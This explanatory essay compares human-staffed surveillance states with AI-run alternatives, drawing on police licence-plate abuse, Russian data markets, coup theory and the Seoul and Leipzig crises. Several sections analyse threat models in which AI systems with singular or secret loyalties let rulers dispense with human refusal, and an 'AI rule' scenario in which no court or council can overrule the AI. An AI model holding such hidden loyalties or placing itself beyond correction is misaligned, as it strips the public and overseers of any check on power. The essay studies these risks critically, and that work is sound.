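# Human-run surveillance states, AI-run alternatives and the concentration of power

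## What surveillance states and AI-run alternatives are

A surveillance state systematically monitors its population in order to control it. Such states have always needed police to follow suspects, clerks to keep files, analysts to read letters and neighbours to inform. Software now does part of this work, and more capable artificial intelligence (AI) may come to do most of it. Writers disagree about whether that would leave the public better or worse off, partly because they have different AI-run alternatives in mind.

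The cosmologist Max Tegmark describes twelve possible futures for humanity in *Life 3.0* (2017). Conn (2017) summarised them in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on the risks of AI. In "1984", named after George Orwell's novel, humans run a surveillance state that bans certain kinds of AI research, so nobody ever builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). In "benevolent dictator", an AI runs society and enforces strict rules. Everybody knows that the AI is in charge, and most people think this is a good thing, though their approval is an assumption of the scenario rather than a forecast.

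Both futures involve strict enforcement but differ in who does it. The rulers of "1984" hold AI back, whereas actual governments have mostly welcomed it as a way to watch people. Another of Tegmark's twelve futures, "enslaved god", is closer to what governments have done. In it, humans confine a superintelligent AI and use it for good or ill, depending on who controls it. None of these scenarios covers a society in which software does the watching and human law limits what anyone may learn from it.

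### Administrators and power

The administrators of a system of surveillance or government are the officials, police, analysts and informants who operate it. An AI administrator is an AI system that takes over their work.

Much surveillance falls outside the definition of a surveillance state. Airports systematically monitor people by X-raying their luggage, for example, but they do it to keep bombs off aircraft. But the purpose of surveillance is hard to judge from outside and can change while the equipment stays the same, so people will often dispute where the boundary lies.

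Adapting a definition from the sociologist Max Weber, Stead and Hobbs define power in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. Power is concentrated when few people or systems make the important decisions and others cannot check or remove them. Both conditions must hold. A prime minister with a large majority makes many important decisions, but voters can remove her at the next election and courts can strike down what she does in the meantime.

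Stead and Hobbs call a case "extreme" only if it meets three conditions: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. They treat AI as the means by which some other actor gains power. The "Benevolent dictator" scenario fits this definition awkwardly, since no human in it needs to hold much power. The broader definition covers the scenario because it refers to "people or systems". That seems right, since a citizen who cannot remove the ruler is in much the same position whether the ruler is a person or a machine.

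### Principals and agents

A driver takes her car to a garage because the brakes squeal. The mechanic tells her that the discs need replacing. She cannot tell whether this is true, and the garage earns more if she has them replaced. Economists call this a principal–agent problem. The driver is the principal, the mechanic is her agent, and the problem is how to get an agent to do what you want when you cannot fully observe them. It arises when the two have different interests and different information. If the mechanic gained nothing from extra work, or if the driver understood brakes, the problem would largely go away. She can get a second opinion, but that costs money, and the second mechanic is also an agent.

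In a surveillance state, a ruler who wants to know who is plotting relies on a ministry, which relies on district offices, whose officers rely on informants. At each step, the person below knows more about what happened than the person above. Informants who are paid for each report have a reason to find something to report, and officers who must show results have a reason to believe them.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who gave a talk on the subject in 2018, thinks software would ease this difficulty. An auditor has to check every human analyst, since any one may stray from the protocol, but needs to check a program only once, even if it is applied in thousands of cases. In *The future of surveillance*, Garfinkel adds that it isn't feasible to work out how often an individual police officer's suspicions prove correct, while facial recognition systems have fairly good accuracy figures. He concedes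 that AI is often a black box but argues that the human brain is more of one. This argument is weaker for large neural networks than for ordinary programs, because their behaviour comes from training and an auditor can't read it off the source code. His point about accuracy figures still holds for neural networks, provided that someone collects the figures under the conditions in which the police use the system.

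In a constitutional state, the government is itself an agent, and the public is its principal. An official who disobeys the government may be cheating the public or protecting it. Whether the disobedience counts as a failure depends on whether one treats the government or the public as the official's principal. Much of the disagreement about AI administrators arises because people have different principals in mind.

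### Three arrangements

A city could use AI to scan its residents' private messages for bomb plots under three quite different arrangements. People on both sides of the debate tend to treat them as the same.

| Arrangement | Who sees the messages | Who decides what happens next | Who can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool of human rulers | The software, and any official whom the rulers admit | The mayor and the police | The mayor, or the staff if enough of them refuse |
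| AI-run surveillance under human rules | The software scans everything; officers see only what the rules release | Officers and judges, within the rules | The council and courts that set and enforce the rules |
| AI rule | The AI system, and anyone it chooses to inform | The AI system | Nobody, unless the AI system allows it |

**AI as a tool of human rulers.** AI software lets the police process more information but leaves the chain of command unchanged. An analyst can search by name and read whole conversations. The same program will find people plotting a bombing or people organising a strike, depending on what the mayor wants. Such systems already exist. The Center for Humane Technology (2026), a US non-profit, reports that companies such as Flock and Axon have installed hundreds of thousands of automated licence-plate readers across the United States, and that AI lets police analyse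 the data these and other systems collect on private citizens. Records of where a car has been can help police find a kidnapper or identify who drove to a political meeting.

A system can be highly automated and still belong to this category. Garfinkel mentions Chinese provinces that used cameras to recognise jaywalkers and fine them automatically. No officer needed to review individual cases, but officials had chosen the offence, the penalty and the places to watch, and could change them when they liked.

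**AI-run surveillance under human rules** is monitoring in which AI examines the data and people see only what set rules allow. Garfinkel explains the idea with a police officer and a bag that may contain a bomb. Without any equipment, the officer must either open the bag and see everything in it, perhaps including personal items, or leave it shut and not learn whether it contains a bomb. With a sniffer dog, he can open the bag only if the dog barks and otherwise let the owner go. If the dog were perfectly accurate, he would learn from it whether there was a bomb and nothing else. The dog also makes the search easier to check, because the owner can see that the officer used one and hear whether it barked.

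In the city, software would take the place of the dog. It would scan every message, and officers would read only those it flagged as likely plots. *Safe crime detection* (Trask, 2017) proposed going further with homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing with data that stay encrypted. Trask combined it with a neural network so that, in principle, surveillance would expose only criminals or terrorists. His prototype worked on a spam-detection dataset, which shows that the method can run but is little evidence of whether software could recognise a bomb plot.

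The analogy with the dog is imperfect in at least two ways. A resident cannot watch the software scan her messages or notice when it flags one, so she has to learn what it did from logs and auditors. Real detectors also make mistakes. If, for illustration, residents send ten million messages a day and the software wrongly flags one in ten thousand, officers will read a thousand innocent messages every day and on most days will probably find no plot. That is far fewer than ten million, but the people who wrote those messages would have some grounds for complaint.

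The rules also create what Garfinkel describes as a trade-off between accountability and security. If the city publishes exactly what triggers a flag, plotters can avoid the trigger, but if it keeps the rule secret, residents cannot tell whether the software is looking for bombs or for something else.

The program could be identical under both arrangements. The difference is whether anybody can hold the mayor to the rules. If he can change the release rule overnight without asking the council or a court, the program is his tool, regardless of its label in the ordinance.

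Under **AI rule**, AI systems rather than people hold final authority over government. The city's AI would decide what counts as a plot, how much of residents' privacy to give up to find one, and what to do with the people it caught. Human police might still make the arrests, but no election, court or council could overrule the AI, which makes this the "benevolent dictator" arrangement.

Final authority is distinct from the amount of work that software does. Automated governance, the use of software to make or carry out government decisions, can occur under any of the three arrangements. A city could automate every step from the scan to the arrest warrant and still not be under AI rule, so long as the council could switch the system off the next morning and manage without it. Stead and Hobbs list technological dependency among the ways power becomes entrenched: a society may come to rely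 on AI because the technology has become essential or because the alternatives have disappeared. A council that has dismissed its analysts and forgotten how they worked keeps its legal right to switch the system off, but may not dare to use it. A city could therefore drift from one arrangement towards another without anyone voting for the change.

### The same staff, blamed and credited

The case for replacing human administrators starts with how they misuse their access when unsupervised. Garfinkel gives the example of US National Security Agency staff, who apparently looked up partners and former partners often enough to have a slang term for it, "LoveInt", short for love intelligence. He observes that software is unlikely to do this unless its design has gone strangely wrong.

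The case for keeping human soldiers and officials starts from rulers' dependence on them. Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, argues that political power has always required the support of soldiers, police and a large bureaucracy, as well as taxpayers willing to pay. Ball, who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but was giving his own views, thinks that autonomous weapons, automated offices and revenue from data centres may soon free states from that dependence. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a member of the research group EuroSafeAI, similarly argues that soldiers could refuse orders and officials could stall, whereas AI agents could be far more loyal. According to the post, societies inherited this check, which nobody designed, because there was no other way to run a state.

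These claims are about the same people and the same feature of their work, which is discretion that their superiors cannot fully observe. An analyst who looks up a former girlfriend is using that discretion, and so is one who deliberately loses a dissident's file. A log of every search would reveal the first and might well reveal the second. For the ruler, both are examples of the principal–agent problem, and a technology that solved it completely would eliminate both.

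However, a single analyst can abuse a database, while a single refusal usually achieves little because the ruler can find somebody else to carry out the order. The LessWrong post notes that scholars of coups therefore model them as coordination games, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. A lone official who leaks a secret programme to the press is an exception. Human staff may therefore commit frequent small abuses and only rarely provide a large restraint, which would make the two very hard to weigh against each other. Neither Ball nor the LessWrong post measures how often refusals have stopped a ruler, and Garfinkel's evidence of abuse is an anecdote about one agency.

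One might hope for software that never snoops on its own initiative and also refuses unlawful orders. The LessWrong post recommends something like this, with AI models that follow the law rather than simply obeying their operator. Two separate questions are whether anyone can build such a system and whether a ruler who could have an obedient one would choose it instead.

Garfinkel and Trask favour surveillance in which software does the monitoring and strict limits govern what people learn. Christiano (2018), in *Surveil things, not people*, worries that one person's share of the world's resources may someday be enough to destroy the world and, as his title suggests, would rather monitor objects than people. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards the view in his title but advocates neither kind of takeover. Ball, Stead and Hobbs, the LessWrong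 post, and a separate article with the same title, *Extreme power concentration*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours all warn that AI could remove rulers' need for human cooperation, a need that has limited them so far. The 80,000 Hours article also warns that a small number of people could end up making all the important decisions about the future.

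## How human administrators corrupt surveillance

Most surveillance systems have rules that limit who may look at which data and for what purposes. Critics of human administrators think that staff break these rules so easily that the public should judge a system by what its staff can do, rather than by what the rules allow. Staff may be tempted to look up former partners, sell data or target political opponents, and their superiors cannot watch them all. If the critics are right, even a modest, well-drafted surveillance law may produce an intrusive system once a few thousand people operate it.

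Staff misuse surveillance for private ends, such as stalking or blackmail. They also sell the information they can access, or sell protection from surveillance, and they enforce the law against political opponents while overlooking the same conduct in others. These abuses have different causes, and replacing the staff with software would reduce stalking much more than it would reduce selective enforcement against political opponents.

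### Private abuse

Private abuse depends on secret access and weak auditing. When an official looks up a woman's records, she usually doesn't find out, so she cannot complain. The official's employer may keep a log of searches, but a log deters few people if nobody reads it.

Documents support Garfinkel's anecdote about "LoveInt". In September 2013 the NSA's inspector general (2013) told Senator Charles Grassley of twelve substantiated cases of intentional misuse of the agency's signals intelligence since the start of 2003. Eight targeted a spouse, a lover or a former partner. One employee suspected an affair after finding a foreign number in her husband's phone. She had the system collect calls on that number, and it recorded her husband. Another employee listened to the calls of foreign women over about five years. A third searched for six of a former girlfriend's email addresses on his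 first day with access and later said he had wanted to practise.

Five of the twelve cases came to light because employees disclosed them, three in connection with a polygraph test. One man admitted in 2011 to a search he had made in 2004. Reviews of search logs uncovered four cases, and an internal compliance office reported another. Within four days, reviewers caught the man who was practising. But they had missed the searches that employees later confessed to, and nobody knows how many other employees never confessed. Seven of the twelve retired or resigned before the agency disciplined them, and the letter records no prosecutions.

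Licence-plate readers give ordinary police officers access similar to what the NSA gives people with security clearances. Flock, the largest supplier in the United States, has about 140,000 active users and more than 120,000 cameras, which record 20 billion plate scans a month. Officers can look up a plate number without a warrant. The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) used police and court records to identify at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing plate readers. In 26 of these cases, investigators said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, former partners, those partners' new partners, or women they wanted to meet.

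One of the 50 was the police chief of a small town in Georgia. Search logs show that he looked up the cars of his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter roughly 600 times, often between midnight and four in the morning. He texted her about where she had been, and she paid mechanics to search her car for a tracker, but there was none. A judge denied her request for a restraining order because she could not prove continuing abuse. The proof was in police records that she could not get and did not feel safe requesting from the force he led. State agents arrested him three months later, and he died before trial.

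Other officers ran far more searches before anyone intervened. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that represents residents suing two cities over the cameras, lists such cases in *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*. They include a Texas officer who allegedly searched more than 10,000 times for his former girlfriend and people she knew, and an Indiana deputy who allegedly ran more than 6,000 illegal searches. According to the Institute, internal investigations first uncovered only a few of the cases, and most surfaced because victims went to the police. Several surfaced because reporters noticed odd patterns in logs that the departments had published.

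Officers must normally give a reason for searching license plate reader data, but they can type almost anything. In a lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, the Institute for Justice (IJ) obtained records of 230,000 searches over two years. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) reports that the entries "cj", "stolen" and "inv" accounted for nearly a third of them, and that one officer repeatedly wrote "la la la la" without anyone noticing. Internal investigators have also been accused of misuse. In Milwaukee, the police department assigned an officer to investigate a colleague's misuse of plate readers, and prosecutors later charged the investigator with tracking people in his own life, according to Mother Jones' *Police keep losing their jobs for using Flock cameras to stalk people* (2026).

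Blackmail requires the same access as stalking but would probably be harder to detect, because a victim who complains risks exposing her secret.

Software is partly responsible for these cases. In 1990, a jealous police chief would have had to sit in a car outside his girlfriend's house. The cameras automated the tracking but let officers choose whom to track, which made an old abuse much easier. This could be a reason to automate the choice as well, or a reason not to have built the network.

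### Selling the files

Officials who sell data have the same secret access as those who use it to stalk people, but their motive is money. Low pay presumably makes this worse, because a clerk on a small salary can earn extra with a few minutes' typing. Higher pay might help, but probably not much while there are many buyers and nobody checks how officials use their access.

Russians call the trade in confidential data *probiv*, roughly "look-up". Mark Galeotti, a writer on Russian security, explained in The Moscow Times (2021) that in practice it means abusing privileged access to databases, usually through one's job, to sell what they contain. Security Boulevard's *Russia’s Crackdown on Probiv Data Leaks May Have Fed the Beast Instead* (2026) describes a web of brokers, corrupt officials and bank workers, with passport details sometimes selling for $10. Such a low price suggests that the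 sellers aren't very afraid of being caught, although some of the data may be old copies that cost nothing to resell.

This market harms ordinary people. The independent Russian outlet Mediazona (2025) describes a stalker who followed his victim using "Rozysk-Magistral", a restricted Interior Ministry system that tracks journeys between cities. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that a black-market provider had used leaked airline databases to compile a list of people who left Russia during the war against Ukraine. Anyone who wanted to find or denounce an emigrant could presumably use the list.

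The best evidence from China comes from newspaper reporters who bought a colleague's personal records. The China Project's *Cashing in on dystopia* (2017) recounts how they paid 700 yuan, about $100, and provided his ID number. They received records of his hotel stays, flights, border crossings, internet cafe visits, property and deposits at the country's four major banks. They also bought another colleague's live phone location. These purchases show that the data was for sale, but not who supplied it.

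*Pantsless Data*, a study by the security company SpyCloud of Chinese data sellers on the messaging app Telegram, found that they call police and bank employees "angels and demons". Some sellers claim to have signed agreements with China's three big telecoms carriers for data on what customers do online. Aurora Johnson, one of the researchers, said in TechNadu's *Facing Hardened Defenses vs Easy Incentives* that corrupt insiders at banks, telecoms companies and public security bureaus sell data for profit. In The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 1.11.25* (2025), she and her colleague Kyla Cardona said that the Chinese market depends on lasting insider access more than other markets do.

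Insiders probably sell Chinese surveillance data, but it is unclear how much of the trade runs through them. SpyCloud has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells protection against stolen data. Much of its evidence consists of advertisements by criminals, who have reason to exaggerate their connections, and the sellers themselves have a phrase for dealers who pass off old data as fresh. SpyCloud knows of no published example of the alleged agreements and could not say whether telecoms employees profit from them. It also could not find the source of a much-repeated estimate that the trade is worth 100 to 150 billion yuan.

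Weak auditing would help explain it. After data leaked from the Shanghai police in 2022, the consultant Michael Frick told Fortune (2022) that the ministry overseeing them was China's "most secretive and least scrutinized" government agency, and perhaps its most data-hungry. Staff at an agency that collects so much data and answers to few outsiders have a lot to sell and little reason to fear getting caught.

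### Choosing whom to charge

Selective enforcement for political ends depends more on broad laws than on secrecy. If nearly everyone breaks some law, an official can pick a person first and then use surveillance to find a charge and the evidence for it.

The American lawyer Harvey Silverglate made an argument of this kind about US federal law in his book *Three Felonies a Day*. A reader's comment beneath Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, a 2026 essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the author Jon Penney, summarised the book as saying that ordinary Americans unwittingly commit three federal crimes a day on average. It is hard to see how anyone could have counted these crimes, but the argument only requires that prosecutors can find an offence to charge most people with if they look hard enough.

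Russia's "foreign agent" label shows the practice more clearly. Hackers obtained emails from a sister company of Roskomnadzor, the state censorship agency, and journalists found in them the names of 804 people on whom staff had collected information that might justify the label. The staff had started with a list of politicians, economists, political scientists and musicians and collected the grounds afterwards. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023) reported that 139 of the 804 already had the label by February 2023. The other 665 may have fitted the legal definition less well, or officials may have been keeping their files for later.

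Unlike a police officer who cheats his employer by stalking his former wife, the people who compiled the list of 804 were probably doing what their employer wanted. In principal–agent terms, the ruler had no disobedient agent to replace, and obedient software would have compiled the list faster.

American cases are harder to classify. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, says that police have used Flock cameras to track abortion patients and spy on protesters. Some of these searches may have been an officer's own idea, and others department policy. The Institute for Justice describes a Texas deputy who searched 83,000 cameras for a woman at her abusive partner's request. She had allegedly had an abortion, so the search served both a private grudge and a political cause.

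Automated enforcement could in principle treat everyone alike. Schneier and Penney imagine a system that detects every jaywalker and litterer and fines them on the spot. They oppose it, partly because less complete enforcement can help change laws. They argue that same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana became legal partly because people could break the law and show others that doing so did no harm. People could not have shown this if a machine had caught every offender.

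Where voters can repeal laws, they may soon repeal a bad one if a machine enforces it against all of them, including the rich. Where they cannot, the ruler can tell the machine whom to ignore, as another of Schneier's readers pointed out. Narrower laws look like a better remedy than either selective or total enforcement, and they work whoever enforces them.

### From abusive staff to automated systems

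These cases show that abuse happens and that existing controls often miss it. To justify replacing human administrators, advocates would also need to know how common the abuse is, whether anything short of automation would curb it, and what the public would lose by removing them.

Nobody knows how common such abuse is. David Ulevitch, a partner at a venture capital firm that has invested in Flock, told The Washington Post that the forty-odd cases involving Flock were "an infinitesimally small number" beside the hundreds of thousands of officers in the country. Fifty accused officers among 140,000 users would be about one in 2,800, but that counts only officers who were caught and reported. Mother Jones put the Institute for Justice's count of stalking cases at 24 in July 2026. A few weeks later, Morales's *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system* put it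 at 47, and by October the list had about ninety entries. The increase probably reflects more people looking for cases rather than a fourfold rise in abuse.

The geography of the cases suggests the same thing. By late August the Institute's wider database, which also includes incidents where cameras misread plates, held 170 entries. Jarrett (2026) noted in *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* that 57 of them came from Georgia, which has about 3 per cent of the US population. Georgia's police may be unusually bad, but Georgia is also one of at least eight states that treat misuse of plate readers as a crime, which gives investigators a reason to pursue it. Flock also began in Atlanta and may have more cameras nearby. A state may have no recorded cases because no one is checking.

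A fair comparison would also count software errors. In September 2026, according to the Institute's database, police in Lexington, Kentucky, went to an innocent couple's home in the middle of the night with guns drawn because a camera had misidentified their truck. No officer had a grudge against the couple, so removing stalkers from the system would not prevent such errors, and might increase them if nobody checked the camera's matches.

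Several remedies keep the staff but limit what they can do. NSA software blocked one employee's search for his home telephone number because it was American, but let him look up his foreign girlfriend's. After the Milwaukee case, the police department took Flock access away from most of its officers. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union wants every search to carry a criminal case number, which would make lies about a search harder to tell and easier to detect. The Institute for Justice wants police to obtain a warrant first. Its lawyer Robert Frommer argues in *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026) that the abuses will otherwise continue.

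A warrant brings in a judge who does not work for the police and can ask what the search is for. But Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Virginia who now advises police agencies and technology vendors, told the Post that officers usually need plate information quickly and that waiting for a warrant could delay their response to threats. This objection is reasonable for a kidnapping but much weaker for the five-thousandth search for the same car. An emergency exception with a review afterwards would address most of the objection.

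Flock itself did something similar in August 2026, when it made its "Audit Assistance" tool compulsory, according to FOX 13 News' *Flock adds new guardrails*. The tool looks for suspicious patterns, such as repeated searches for one plate or searches by off-duty officers, and locks out the users it flags until someone reviews them. By the end of the year, officers will also have to enter a case code. They can skip it in an emergency, but doing so triggers an automatic review. Flock also cut its standard storage period from 30 days to seven, though The Spokesman-Review's *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network* notes that existing customers can keep their old settings.

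There is some evidence that the tool works. Morales describes a Kentucky officer who allegedly ran 2,048 searches for cars belonging to his child's mother between January and May, 241 of them while she had a protection order against him. He had listed drug investigations as the reason. The tool flagged him on a Monday and he was in custody by Tuesday. In Albany, Georgia, the police department fired five officers after similar alerts. A company and police chiefs chose these cases to show that the system polices itself, and nobody has published how many abusive searches the tool misses. Still, the cases suggest that software that monitors staff can catch some of the abuse that people cite as a reason to replace the staff.

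The tool's obvious weakness is that it sends its alerts to an administrator at the officer's own agency. The Institute's list of accused users includes several police chiefs and a sheriff. An alert about the chief in Georgia might well have gone to someone who worked for him, or to the chief himself. The automatic lock-out helps, but somebody then has to decide whether to lift it. An outside auditor would fix this for human staff, and an AI system would need one just as much.

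### Bribery as an escape route

A corrupt official is sometimes useful to the people he watches. If a ministry puts a woman on a list of strike organisers and the clerk who keeps the list takes bribes, she may be able to pay him to warn her before the arrest, misspell her name at the border or lose her file. She has no such option if the clerk is honest or is a program. The bribe may save her life if the government is brutal, but criminals can use the same loophole under a decent government.

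It is hard to know how often this happens, since neither the clerk nor the woman has any reason to record it. The probiv trade at least shows that officials in a modern surveillance state will break its rules for quite small sums. An official who will sell someone's travel records would probably also sell that person a warning.

This argument has limits, because bribery helps only people with money and the right contacts, and a poor organiser may have neither. The clerk can also sell her file to her enemies. Worse, if people pay to get off the list, he has a reason to put more people on it, so some of those who pay would have been in no danger from an honest clerk. Whether people under surveillance are better off with a bribable police force than an incorruptible one seems to depend mostly on how the law would treat them if officials applied it faithfully.

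### The public's losses and the ruler's

Corruption can harm the public or weaken the ruler. A stalker with access to police systems terrifies his victim but does little more than embarrass the government. An official who sells the names of secret agents threatens the ruler and may help the public. Officials can also weaken the ruler without selling anything, by sending false reports upwards or refusing orders.

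A single database can be used for both kinds of corruption. Rozysk-Magistral, the travel system that the Russian stalker used, was also central to a 2020 investigation by the investigative outlets Bellingcat and The Insider. They identified the agents of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, who had tailed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny before his poisoning. The journalists used the same market that lists wartime emigrants, where sellers generally do not ask what buyers intend to do with the data.

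Governments have a stronger motive to stop the leaks that hurt them. Mediazona reports that after the Navalny investigation, the authorities arrested at least one police officer in Samara for leaking data from the travel system. In 2025 the Russian state began a wider crackdown on probiv. The lawyer Sarkis Darbinyan told Meduza (2025), another independent Russian outlet, that investigative reports were exposing officials, agents and soldiers along with ordinary citizens. In his view, a state that spies on its citizens should expect some of them to spy on it in return. China may face similar leaks. In a separate analysis, SpyCloud describes a seller who offered what he said was data from companies that hack for the central government.

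The crackdown also reached people close to the state. Mediazona's *Breached* (2025) reports that a Moscow court ordered the detention of two men over a data service called Solaris, one with alleged ties to the FSB and the other a former Defence Ministry official. Security Boulevard suggests that the crackdown may have made the leaks worse. A ruler who relies on people to guard his databases also needs people to catch the guards who sell data, and some of those investigators may be selling it too. He therefore has his own reasons to replace them all with software. Software could end the stalking and the sale of emigrants' names, but journalists would also lose the records that led them to Navalny's pursuers.

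## How human administrators restrain rulers

A ruler who replaces his staff with software gets rid of the clerk who sells files, but also of the clerk who might have refused to open one. Ball and others worry about losing the second clerk. Their many-hands argument, named for the many people whose cooperation a ruler needs, has four steps:

1. Nobody governs or seizes power alone. Somebody has to collect the taxes, guard the buildings, read the files and make the arrests.
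2. The people who do this work can refuse, and those who dare not refuse can leak, stall or do the job badly.
3. AI systems could do the same work, and would do it as instructed.
4. Whoever commands those systems would therefore need the consent of fewer people.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step, that a ruler needs enough soldiers, but this doesn't mean the ruler needs any particular soldier. The second step is true of some people at some times, and most of the dispute is about how many and when. The third step contains two claims, that software could be good enough to replace a police officer and that it would obey unlawful orders. Somebody could build software that does the job but declines such orders. The conclusion is only comparative, because even an automated police force needs people to run the power stations and repair the machines, though they would probably struggle to stop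 an order on the night it was given.

The law professor Matthew Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, applies this reasoning to policing. A commander who wants a monopoly of force in a town must currently win over its police. Automated enforcement would reduce how many officers he needs, and Tokson thinks that at the extreme, one person in control of the system could dominate an area without any human allies. Tokson also expects that human police are likely to hesitate before firing on peaceful protesters, whereas automated systems "will do as ordered". And a fully automated process has no employee who could leak its files to a journalist.

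Tokson asserts this obedience without demonstrating it, and the robots that American police now own are far from able to control a town. New York, for example, has tried a 400-pound cone-shaped robot with cameras and microphones. Tokson is concerned about later machines, and one of his remedies follows from the many-hands argument. He wants a human operator to control a police robot manually in most situations where it might use deadly force, which would leave at least one person able to refuse.

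Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply the argument to coups in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought. Once AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader can replace the people who might have blocked him. In the report's simplest scenario, AI systems have a singular loyalty, meaning that they openly obey one person or office instead of the law. A president could fill the army with such systems without hiding it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry about secret loyalties, which a developer could build into a system, and about a small group having sole access to the most capable AI.

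Davidson expects AI companies to be the first places where leaders can do without some of the people they now depend on. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that hundreds of people help to develop a leading model, so anyone who tried to make it serve a faction would risk a colleague noticing and reporting it. Once obedient AI systems do the research, a single executive could order such a change without needing any human to carry it out. He thinks companies can avoid this by automating one team at a time and keeping people in charge of each. He assumes in the interview that AI systems do what their operators tell them, so he says little about systems that pursue their own aims.

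### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a count in which coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. Rulers have tried keeping the army small, setting up rival forces and promoting officers from groups that do well under the regime, but most of these measures make the army less effective. So even a dictator whom voters cannot remove has to keep some armed people content.

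McMahon and Slantchev think the usual account of the dilemma does not consider that a general who overthrows the ruler must then face the threat the army was there to meet, whether a foreign power or a rebellion. Let p be his chance of beating the ruler, q his chance of beating the threat, and c the cost of attempting a coup. Let b be the value to him of his present position, on a scale where ruling the country himself is worth 1. He can expect b × q if he stays loyal and p × q − c if he rebels, so he rebels only when q × (p − b) is greater than c.

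Suppose that p is 0.75, b is 0.3 and c is 0.2. If the threat is weak and the general would beat it three times in four, the left-hand side is about 0.34 and he rebels. If the threat is grave and he would beat it one time in three, the left-hand side is 0.15 and he stays loyal, because he would probably lose the country soon after taking it. Grave threats can thus make armies safer for the ruler. In the model, the danger comes from uncertainty about the threat. A ruler who overestimates it gives the army more than it needs. The generals usually know more about the threat than he does, which makes this another principal–agent problem.

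An obedient AI army would make none of these calculations because it would not try to replace the general or the ruler, so the ruler could make it as strong as he liked. The dilemma would remain, because the engineers able to change whom the system obeys would become the guardians, but there would be far fewer of them than there are officers in an army.

It isn't obvious that the public should regret this. Soldiers independent enough to remove a tyrant can also remove an elected government, so their ability to refuse a president's orders helps the public only if they use it on the right occasions. According to Davidson, there were more than 200 successful military coups in the second half of the twentieth century, mostly in countries that were not mature democracies.

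### Seoul, December 2024

The most recent well-documented case began late on 3 December 2024, when South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television and helicopters carried armed soldiers to the National Assembly. The constitutional-law blog I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* records that he ordered troops to drag lawmakers out and tried to track the whereabouts of judges and politicians. Other forces occupied the National Election Commission.

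Staff and lawmakers barricaded the doors and pushed the soldiers back. Tokson recounts that an opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle. The soldier pulled it free and pointed it at her, but backed down when she asked if he wasn't ashamed of himself. Within three hours, according to News Ghana's *South Korea Jails Former President for Life Over Martial Law*, 190 of the 300 members had voted unanimously to lift martial law. Yoon gave in about six hours after his announcement, and there were no casualties.

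It is hard to say how many soldiers disobeyed. Prosecutors alleged that Yoon told one commander to break down the doors even if it meant shooting. Yoon denied this, so some of the restraint may have been refusal and some may have been the absence of a clear order. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it said the Assembly had been able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their duties passively. That description seems about right, since most of the troops turned up but did not try very hard.

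Hong Jang-won, then deputy director of the National Intelligence Service, testified that the head of military counter-intelligence asked him to help locate politicians on an arrest list, and that he did not do so. Yoon disputed his account. If Hong was telling the truth, his refusal mattered because the people planning the arrests needed another agency's help. They would not have had to ask him if they could have searched a national location database themselves.

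Other officials did as Yoon wanted. Dong-Ilbo's *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection* (2026) reports that the court that sentenced him to life imprisonment in February 2026 also convicted the former heads of the national and Seoul police for key roles that included helping to blockade the Assembly. Yoon has appealed against his life sentence. He bypassed his cabinet without using any technology. He called in 11 of its members shortly before the broadcast, and several later testified that he had simply informed them of his decision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

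The Straits Times' *Top court upholds South Korean ex-president Yoon's 7-year jail sentence* reports that after Yoon's impeachment, his bodyguards used human chains and barbed wire to keep out investigators with an arrest warrant, and that the Supreme Court has ruled this was not legitimate security work. When the investigators came back in mid-January, most of the guards stood aside. Their orders had hardly changed, but by then it was fairly clear which side would win.

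Other factors also helped decide the outcome. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) credits civic resistance, including mass street protests, with effectively halting the decree. South Korean law let a majority of the Assembly demand an end to martial law, which gave hesitant soldiers a lawful authority to defer to besides the president. The plan was also poor. If the troops had sealed the building before the lawmakers arrived, even reluctant soldiers might have been able to keep them out.

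### Leipzig, October 1989

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched around the ring road of Leipzig, in East Germany, to demand reform. The security forces let them pass, although the government had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen, and local hospitals had prepared for gunshot wounds. Three days before the march, a militia commander had written in the city's newspaper that his men would stop counter-revolution with weapons if they had to. The marchers knew that the Chinese army had killed protesters in Beijing in June and that East Germany's leaders had approved.

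Several officials helped bring this about. Three local secretaries of the ruling party joined the conductor Kurt Masur and two others in an appeal for calm, which loudspeakers carried across the city centre. Some militiamen had stayed away or said they would not use force. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting head of the party in the district, telephoned Berlin for instructions. Egon Krenz, a senior member of the leadership, promised to call back, but Hackenberg told the forces to hold off before he did, choosing not to wait for an order that might have been terrible.

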